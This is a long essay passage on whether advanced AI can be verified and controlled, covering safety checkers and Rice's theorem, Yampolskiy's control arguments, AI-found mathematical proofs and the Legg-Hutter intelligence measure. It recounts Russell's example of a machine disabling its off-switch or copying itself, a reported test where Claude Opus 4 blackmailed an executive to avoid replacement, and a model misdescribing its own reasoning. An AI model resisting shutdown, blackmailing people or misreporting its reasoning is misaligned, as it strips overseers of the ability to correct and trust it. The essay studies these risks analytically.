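Computability theory does have a useful lesson for testing AI. Running a program can show that it halts, but not that it never will. Similarly, a system that solves a problem is clearly able to, but one that fails may have needed more time, better tools or clearer instructions. Tests can therefore show that a system has reached a level of ability, but rarely that it hasn't. A rule that takes effect only when a system passes a test will tend to take effect late, so lawmakers and companies have reason to set the threshold well below the level that worries them.

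### A checker that errs on the side of caution

People don't have to judge every program correctly. They have to accept no harmful programs and enough harmless ones to be useful. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reads the programs an AI assistant writes and decides whether each may run. In the main example, the forbidden action is opening a safe. A crude but cautious checker could reject every program whose text contains the command to open it:

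| Program | Does it open the safe? | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prints a greeting and stops | No | Accept |
| Opens the safe at once | Yes | Reject |
| Contains the command in a line that never runs | No | Reject |
| Looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe if it finds one | Nobody knows | Reject |

If the command is the only way to open the safe, this checker never accepts a harmful program. It wrongly rejects the third program and perhaps the fourth. But it doesn't have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, because it can reject a program without determining what the program would do.

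Pérez-Acle states the general condition as

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

where P is the set of all safe programs, A is the set the checker accepts, and O is the set it must accept to be useful. The 2021 theorem covers the case in which O and P are the same, so that the checker has to accept every safe program. If O is smaller, a suitable checker may exist. Linux already uses one for small programs that run inside the core of the operating system, and it rejects any program that it cannot prove safe.

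A cautious checker rejects some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle measured how many using toy programs. A crude checker like the one above accepted 72 per cent of safe machines with three internal states, but only 47 per cent of those with five. Better methods reject fewer. Among 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, they decided 98 per cent of cases without a mistake, giving a verdict only when they had proof. Useful programs are vastly longer, so we can infer little from these figures about how many safe programs a cautious checker would reject in practice.

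Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that hard cases were rare. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one whose behaviour the study could determine. This is only slightly reassuring, because a superintelligence might write programs that are far from random. But a cautious checker does not need hard cases to be rare, because it rejects any program without adequate proof of safety, however able the author. If the rule is right and the checker has no bugs, a simple checker can enforce the rule on a much more intelligent author. This is an exception to the claim that the less able cannot control the more able.

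The exception is narrow because harming people, unlike opening a safe, is not an exact event. Nobody has written a rule that covers, for example, accurate advice that leads to disaster ten years later. Pérez-Acle likewise warns that specifying a forbidden operation is not the same as modeling harm.

### Building the proof along with the system

Developers could build an AI whose safety follows from its design, rather than inspect a finished one. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Developers could build infinitely many systems this way, all with that property.

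Melo and colleagues also want every system to be certain to halt. An ordinary neural network already is, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Checking its answer to every possible input would be possible in principle but impractical, because a message of 125 characters contains 1,000 bits, which allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, or about 10³⁰¹. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest using a second program to check each answer and replacing any answer that fails with a default that is known to be acceptable. The guarantee holds only if the second program checks answers correctly, which they assume.

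Another method, proof-carrying code, requires whoever writes a program to supply a proof that it is safe. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the checker can be small. AI systems that prove long-standing theorems may be able to write these proofs too. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity, but presents this as a reason to move towards proof-based verification.

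Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is decidable for them in principle. This is of limited practical help, because even a machine with 300 bits of memory (less than 40 bytes) has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Checking only a program's first T steps is more useful, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about those steps must, for some programs, do about as much work as running them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a randomised method can check safety efficiently over a fixed number of steps. Neither result covers harm that comes after the last step checked.

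Another possible way around the impossibility result is to accept some errors. Alfonseca and colleagues allow that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as one likes, though never zero. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that the impossibility still holds when a small margin of error is allowed. Whether it does depends on the kind of error. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can have even a two-thirds chance of being right about every individual program, because one could turn it into a checker that is always right. But a checker can be right about nearly all programs and wrong about a few. Those few could include the programs that matter, so it is better for a checker to err by refusing programs.

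Systems that rewrite themselves raise a harder problem. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether an AI that people have certified as safe will still be safe after its next change. This too is a question about behaviour, so under the paper's assumptions Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can answer it for every system. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can be permanently certified as safe. An AI supervisor would not help, because any adequate supervisor would be just as hard to certify. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system, and that the theorem does not show that self-modifying systems are actually unsafe.

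Its conclusion goes further than its theorem. Suppose that version 1 of a program prints the number 1, version 2 prints the number 2, and so on. The program never stops changing, but a one-line proof shows that every version only prints a number. AI developers could likewise allow only changes that come with a proof of safety, and keep the old version until a checker has accepted the new one. The checker would not need to be as capable as the AI. Gumbau Mezquita says that restrictions of this kind sacrifice generality or speed. They do, and companies in a race may refuse to accept them, but safety would still be possible.

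### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Yampolskiy (2020) makes a much wider claim in *On Controllability of AI*: people cannot fully control an advanced AI by any method. He accepts that a program that only plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, but his claim concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

Yampolskiy illustrates four kinds of control with a self-driving car and the order "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

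Each step protects the passenger better from a foolish order and leaves more of the decision to the car. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both". He supports this by arguing that no machine can obey an order to disobey, and that delegated control is not control. The two kinds of control in between give up some safety for some control, or the reverse.

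This trade-off is real, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. The four kinds describe how a machine interprets orders, not whether people can overrule it. A passenger on the way to the gym can stop the car with a working brake pedal, however the car interprets requests. Without one, the passenger depends on the car to obey a request to stop.

Yampolskiy also allows for a compromise in which people give up some capability to keep some control, and says such a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. He does rule out complete safety, and argues that when extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". But a 1 per cent chance of extinction is far better than a 50 per cent chance, even if both are unacceptable.

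The wider case includes claims that advanced AI is unexplainable, unverifiable and unpredictable. Yampolskiy has argued that it is unexplainable because a full account of a complex decision would be too long for a person to follow, and a shorter one would leave something out. This is also true of decisions by large companies, yet auditors manage with partial accounts. People overseeing an AI might need to know only whether it is lying to them, though that may be very hard to find out.

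Yampolskiy uses the term "unverifiability" to mean that proofs, software and intelligent agents cannot be verified completely. Every verifier could contain an error, so it needs its own verifier, and so on without end. Mathematicians limit this problem by using proof checkers small enough for many people to inspect, and by checking important proofs with more than one checker. Some doubt about the checkers always remains, but it can be much smaller than the doubt about the system they are checking.

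### Predicting the result but not the moves

The point that nobody can foresee every move of a much stronger player comes from Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies it to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers had to give up the ability to foresee, without a computer's help, which moves it would make.

The programmers could still predict something more important than Deep Blue's moves. As Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out, they knew it would try to win, and the stronger a program gets, the surer people can be of the result. Under the Elo formula, equal players each have an expected score of 50 per cent, but a player rated 800 points higher has an expected score of 99 per cent. The weaker player can therefore forecast the result almost perfectly while having little idea what the next move will be.

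In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use results by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even if they are right, people may still be able to predict the behavior that matters.

However, Deep Blue's programmers could predict the result because they had chosen its goal. Developers who train an AI can't yet be sure what goals it has learned. If its goals conflict with theirs and it is far more capable than they are, they can predict with some confidence that they will lose. Vinge's point also applies to an AI that designs a more intelligent successor. The designer cannot foresee everything its successor will do, so it has to judge the design by general reasoning, like the reasoning used to prove something about a program.

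### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy complains that research on controlling AI assumes the problem is solvable, although nobody has shown that it is. According to a publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, he thinks that nobody should develop AI without such a proof. In his book, quoted by Courthouse News, he makes the stronger claim that people will not find a safe design for superintelligence because "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist".

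One could accept some version of the demand for proof without believing that control is impossible, because the demand is about who should bear the risk. Drug companies have to provide evidence that a new drug is safe, and regulators don't have to prove that it is dangerous. The claim that no safe design exists covers every design anyone could ever think of, and Yudkowsky, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, calls such claims enormously strong because one counterexample would refute them. The theorems don't establish that claim, since they allow for systems that people restrict or build together with proofs. Yampolskiy doesn't seem to hold to it consistently either. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Yampolskiy suggests that research might raise the chance of an aligned and controllable AI from 1 per cent to perhaps 2 per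 cent.

No technology comes with a proof that it will never do harm. Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, told the same magazine's contributor that the real world offers only "good enough" and "not good enough". Yudkowsky and Soares are about as pessimistic as Yampolskiy, but in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* they say they don't demand mathematical proof and that society is right to take justified risks. They argue instead that the danger is extreme and arises by default, because developers grow AI systems whose drives are only loosely related to what anyone intended. That argument depends on how training shapes an AI's goals and how capable the AI becomes, not on the halting problem, and no theorem about all possible programs can settle those questions.

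## From AlphaGo to the proofs of 2026: does it matter whether AI thinks like people?

Whether people can control an AI depends partly on how it thinks, which raises two separate questions. The first is whether an AI has to think like people to surpass them. If it does, a very different kind of system would stall at some point. The second is whether thinking like people would make an AI easier or harder to control. Games and mathematics are good places to start, because people can check who won a game or whether a proof is valid without agreeing on how the AI thinks.

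### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than their opponent. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Players had long avoided such moves so early in the game because they let the opponent take safe territory along the side. Professional commentators first assumed the move was a mistake, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (Bailey, 2017) reports that Lee took 15 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo, found the move inhuman and beautiful.

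AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that merely calculated probabilities, but decided it was creative when he saw this move.

AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing the move at one in 10,000. One of its neural networks had learned from expert games to predict human moves, and another estimated who would win from a given position. The program used the predictions to choose which moves to search first, but its search found that this unlikely move led to good positions, so it played the move despite the low estimate. A surprising move doesn't prove that the player thinks unlike a human, though. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about one in 10,000, and won.

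In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days it beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to none. It rediscovered many sequences that human experts use, and later dropped some of them for variations that people had not tried. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at winning. In Go, a program did not need human examples to surpass people.

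### The unit distance problem

In 2026 AI settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. One of them was Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart.

In a large square grid of *n* points whose neighbouring points are one unit apart, almost every point has four others at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. But almost every point has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes one unit, we get about 8*n* pairs one unit apart. Erdős applied this trick to larger and larger distances. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the number of such pairs would grow only barely faster than the number of points.

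An OpenAI model disproved this in May. As Scientific American describes it, the construction takes points from a higher-dimensional grid and flattens them onto the page like a shadow. OpenAI (2026) states the result as at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. Doubling the number of points then multiplies the guaranteed number of pairs by 2^1.014, or about 2.02. That is only about 1 per cent more than double, but Erdős had expected the excess to shrink towards zero as the number of points grew.

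Mathematicians who checked the argument found it fairly familiar. Arul Shankar called it a very "human" proof, though an extremely ingenious one. Number theorists already knew the tools, but it was surprising that they applied to a question in plane geometry. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample and considered a similar route, but found it intimidating. He suggested that AI may have an edge because it can keep going through such calculations without getting overwhelmed. Timothy Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, since a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He also bet that progress was not about to level off.

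The published reasoning and proof may look human partly because they were edited. Smithsonian magazine notes that OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning and a proof that mathematicians had rewritten, but withheld the original output.

### From three formulas to 17 million lines

The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Suppose that such a formula always keeps nearby points apart. The conjecture held that it must then keep all points apart, however distant. In July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that this is false for lists of three or more numbers. It turns (x, y, z) into a new list with these three entries:

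(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The formula for the Jacobian conjecture counterexample sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand. Tao (2026) writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that in this form it looks like "a massive miracle". For the formula to keep nearby points apart, 1,329 coefficients have to vanish, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Brute force would therefore have been very unlikely to find it. But mathematicians soon explained the example geometrically, and Tao reworked their explanation to use fewer miracles, which suggests that at least part of its strangeness came from how it was presented.

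On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The two look almost alike, but while computers can work out the determinant of a large table in a manageable number of steps, the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

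Three days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the prime numbers stay close to a known average pattern. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had run the code. Two tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

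Nobody has read the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis all the way through. A written version is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge first gave the length as more than 250,000 pages, then called that a joke. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

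The proof nonetheless builds on human mathematics. After a very early look, Tao (2026) judged in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theory that links number theory to other fields. People also helped find the proof. Torres (2026) summarises reporting in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it took months of repeated work under expert guidance, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

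Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' Move 37 moment. In both cases AI started from what people knew and found something they hadn't. But Go players could soon see what Move 37 did for AlphaGo's position, while mathematicians may need years to find the main ideas in the Riemann proof. These results look alien mostly because the work is so extensive and painstaking, and much less because of its concepts.

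### Submarines and birds

In 1984 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. A submarine crosses the ocean whether or not we call that swimming. Russell and Peter Norvig make a similar point in their AI textbook when they write that engineers achieved flight after they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that if you analysed a program and found that it would carry out a plan to destroy humanity, learning that it was also conscious would not change your prediction.

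It seems that AI doesn't have to think like people to surpass them. The mathematical problems are especially strong evidence because the whole profession had failed to solve them. But a machine's method still affects which results it can get. An aircraft flies faster than any bird but can't land on a twig, and an AI that works differently from people may likewise have very uneven abilities.

From the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on having a body and on a sense of what matters in a situation, which nobody can write down as rules. By 1992 neural networks could learn from examples, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had needs and a body like ours. Language models have neither, yet they write programs and prove theorems that nobody had proved before, so his prediction about bodies has failed for work with text and symbols.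 His criticism of rules has held up better, because the systems that succeeded mostly learned from examples instead of following rules written by experts. Skilled physical work is a fairer test of whether a body matters, and AI has advanced more slowly there.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a broader case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that a computer can run only what mathematics can describe, and that no mathematical model can describe a system as complex as the human brain and body well enough to reproduce its intelligence. They conclude that machines will never have general intelligence like ours, and in particular will never master human language.

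Landgrebe and Smith's claim about language can be tested. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then say which was which. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a character, participants took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that five minutes is too short to show mastery. A deeper problem with their argument is that even if nobody can simulate a brain, an AI may not need to, just as an aircraft doesn't simulate a bird.

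They also hold that machines will never have a will of their own, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle this. The answer would make little practical difference to the people supervising a system that pursues a goal and works around obstacles.

Others object that results without understanding are worth less. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight, a definition the 17 million lines do not yet meet. They are making a claim about what mathematics is for, not predicting that AI will fail at anything. But there is a real loss behind their objection. In September, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to a famous problem about fluids could spoil that problem as a source of further advances, because mathematicians often learn more from the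 search than from the answer.

### Would an unfamiliar mind want power?

A mind unlike ours might be safer. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is different from wanting something. People combine intelligence with a taste for dominance, he says, because they are products of natural selection, a competitive process. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same case in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that AI did not evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no urge to dominate unless someone builds one in.

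In an online debate that year, Russell replied to LeCun with the example of a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for bringing the coffee and has a 10 per cent chance of being switched off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.9. If it can first disable the switch for a penalty of 0.01, its expected reward rises to 0.99, so the best plan is to disable the switch. This holds even if the machine has no wish for power or fear of death, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

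LeCun answered that designers would have to be very foolish to leave out safeguards. In this example, a penalty of more than 0.09 for disabling the switch is enough to make the machine leave it alone. But the penalty covers only that action. The machine could also distract the person or start a copy of itself elsewhere, and the designers would have to anticipate each of these. Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't bring a love of dominance with it, but this is less reassuring than they suggest, because instrumental convergence doesn't require a love of dominance.

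Their argument also fits language models less well than chess programs, because language models learn from the writing of people, who did evolve. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in a simulated business. In one test, the model could learn from e-mails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and the model may have been imitating a familiar kind of story. But blackmail is just as harmful when it comes from imitation, and nobody had deliberately given the model a survival instinct.

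### Shared concepts or good imitations

People worry that they could not predict an unfamiliar mind or explain to it what they value. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes one of AlphaGo's creators as having no idea what moves it would come up with. That unpredictability was harmless because AlphaGo's creators, like Deep Blue's, had chosen its goal. If a much more general system had no concept close to "harm", its developers would have trouble even telling it what to avoid.

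Language models may be better placed, because they are trained on text full of human concepts. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the odd one out among three objects, collected 4.7 million such choices covering 1,854 objects, and identified 66 features that explained them. People could easily interpret most of these features, such as whether something is an animal or food. The features also partly matched patterns of activity in the human brain.

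Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that capable AI systems are converging on a shared picture of the world. They compared which items different networks treat as similar, and found that better language models matched networks trained only on images more closely. But the match was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people and found that the models formed much the same broad categories but did worse on finer distinctions, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin.

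A model can also describe its work in human terms while doing something else. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school. It had apparently learned this explanation from human writing but developed its own method of adding.

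Something similar has happened with proofs. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. Anyone who studied the written proof was therefore not studying the argument the computer had checked. People overseeing an AI could make the same mistake, with higher stakes, if they rely on its account of its own reasoning.

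Even if an AI shared every human concept, that would not be enough to control it. It could understand exactly what people mean by harm without caring about it, and understanding what people believe makes it easier to deceive them. Shared concepts help people give instructions and interpret the AI's behaviour, but they don't determine what it will pursue.

### Can people learn from a stronger mind?

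People have a better chance of supervising an AI if they can learn its ideas. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) looked for this learning in 5.8 million moves played by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman Go program compared the player's estimated chance of winning with what it would have been after the program's own choice. The quality of play hardly changed for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo beat Lee. Players also made more moves that nobody had played in that position before, and these new moves became better. But players may have memorised some of the program's moves without understanding them, and the comparison over time can't fully separate the effect of AlphaGo's example from that of the training software that followed.

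Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people ideas directly from AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that also plays chess. They searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to ideas about good play, and kept only the ideas that did not appear in human games and that helped a weaker network choose better moves. Four grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

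All four players improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. One went from solving none of the puzzles to 42 per cent, and another from 38 to 44 per cent. But four players is a very small sample, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the gain came from practice with this type of puzzle. The study also provides no evidence about the ideas that the researchers discarded because the weaker network could not learn them. Still, the results make it plausible that some of what a superhuman system knows is new to experts but possible for them to learn.

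Mathematicians have learned from some AI proofs more easily than from others. Smithsonian magazine reports that after the unit distance result, Sawin, Thomas Bloom and colleagues used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems. Bloom, who had already thought about the conjecture a good deal, said that people try harder once they know something might be possible. The Riemann proof has been harder to absorb. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to it, drafted by 22 November with the help of three AI systems. That draft still relied on thirteen steps that it did not fully prove.

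AI can also read proofs for people. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Mathematicians can check a reported gap themselves, but if an AI reported no problems, they would have to trust it or read the proof themselves.

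## Legg and Hutter's measure: can intelligence be put on a single scale?

A chess rating shows which player is stronger, and a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true. "Smarter than all of humanity" covers every skill at once, so measuring it seems to require combining chess, proofs, persuasion and everything else into one score. The best-known formula for this comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter.

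After collecting some 70 definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus, and Genewein and colleagues draw on it when they treat intelligence as a continuum. Legg and Hutter then turned the sentence into mathematics:

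Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action from what it has seen so far, such as a person or a program.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal, so a game of chess might pay 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
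- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **Υ(π)**, the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted sum of its rewards.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments and the total must be finite. Legg and Hutter also wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

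Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. Chess has a small weight because describing its rules takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. A crude program that repeats whichever action has brought the most reward so far would score higher. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

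Nobody can build AIXI or work out any agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore estimates scores by testing agents on a sample of randomly generated programs.

### How the weights decide the winner

A toy version with three environments shows how the measure works. The complexities are unrealistically small to keep the arithmetic easy.

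| Environment | Complexity (bits) | Weight | Generalist's reward | Chess specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a signal | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Finding the way through a maze | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The generalist scores ½ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.6 + ⅛ × 0.1, or about 0.61. The specialist scores ½ × 0.4 + ¼ × 0.5 + ⅛ × 1.0 = 0.45, so the generalist is more intelligent by this measure.

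But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose we choose a language that has a ready-made command for chess but needs a longer program to describe copying a signal. Chess then has a complexity of 1 bit and copying has 3. The generalist's score falls to about 0.31 and the specialist's rises to about 0.68, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another with a translator, so changing the language changes an environment's complexity by no more than the translator's length. But even a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple, but they had no proof.

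In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the choice of language can drastically change an agent's score. They describe an environment in which the first action determines whether the agent receives the maximum reward forever or nothing forever. In a language that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, an agent that happens to choose the right action scores above 0.999, and one that chooses the wrong action scores below 0.001. The measure remains universal because every other environment still has some weight.

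A more elaborate version gives most of the weight to an environment that gives no reward once an agent departs from a chosen pattern of behaviour. Leike and Hutter used it to prove that, for any agent a computer can run, some choice of language brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. An agent that does nothing can score near the top, and AIXI can score near the bottom. They call the measure "entirely subjective", even though Hutter helped invent it.

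These languages are contrived, but excluding them requires a way to decide which languages are natural. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural languages mathematically, by how easily they simulate one another, and found that this method gives no answer. Requiring a short translator to some standard language doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard.

Some comparisons are still sound despite the theorem. Almost any sensible weighting would put a person above Deep Blue, for example. But the weights have to come from outside the formula, and they matter most when each side is well ahead in some tasks and well behind in others, as people and AI are today.

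### Vague, centred on humans or unreal

Critics of a single scale for intelligence make three objections that are easy to confuse. The first is that the scale is vague, because nobody can say how much each skill should count. The second is that it is centred on humans, because people choose the tasks. The third, and most serious, is that intelligence is not a single thing that a scale could measure.

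The toy example illustrates Chilson and Schwitzgebel's charge of vagueness. They argue that another formula about as plausible will always give a very different score. They add that the human standard keeps moving. People regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it.

Measures of intelligence can be accused of being human-centred. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and that people cannot detect electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid favouring any species by including every computable environment. In a 2017 essay on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that Einstein would score rather low on such a measure, because people are bad at most possible problems, such as spotting the two pixels on a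 television screen that have the same colour. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a human would do.

A scale that doesn't favour people may therefore leave out much of what people care about. But a human-centred list of tasks seems right for the question of control, because any struggle between people and an AI would involve power stations, computer networks, laboratories and governments, and skill at echolocation would make little difference.

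The writer Kevin Kelly makes the claim that general intelligence isn't real at all central to a 2017 essay. He compares a scale of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with fish on a low rung and people at the top. Biologists have abandoned that ladder because every living species has been evolving for equally long. Kelly argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence either. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at much else. Kelly expects AI to be "extra-human" in the same way, better at some kinds of thinking and worse at others.

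Kelly also argues that no mind can be the best at everything, because engineers must always trade one strength for another. Machines as a class have beaten human muscles at every measurable feat, yet no single machine can do everything an average person's body can. This is a fair description of cranes and cars, but a company can put a chess engine, a translator and a theorem prover on the same computer, and an AI agent can use whichever it needs.

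The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Felten accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that "smarter than humans" still has meaning. He gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every professional centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, so nobody needs to weigh running against throwing to see who is the better player. One of Felten's readers objected that people know which skills make a good centre fielder but have no agreed list for intelligence. This is a real difficulty, but an incomplete list can still be useful.

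François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects that intelligence is always tied to a situation. In a 2017 essay he doubted that a human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days. He argued that a brain works well only with the body, upbringing and culture that suit it. In 2019 he added that high test scores show skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, whereas intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. Intelligence in this sense is still a quantity, but it depends on a stated range of tasks and on what the system already knew.

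Chollet's point counts against the idea that a brilliant program could do anything while cut off from the outside world. It is a weaker objection when the AI has internet access, tools and training on most of what humanity has written, because its situation already resembles an office worker's.

### No free lunch

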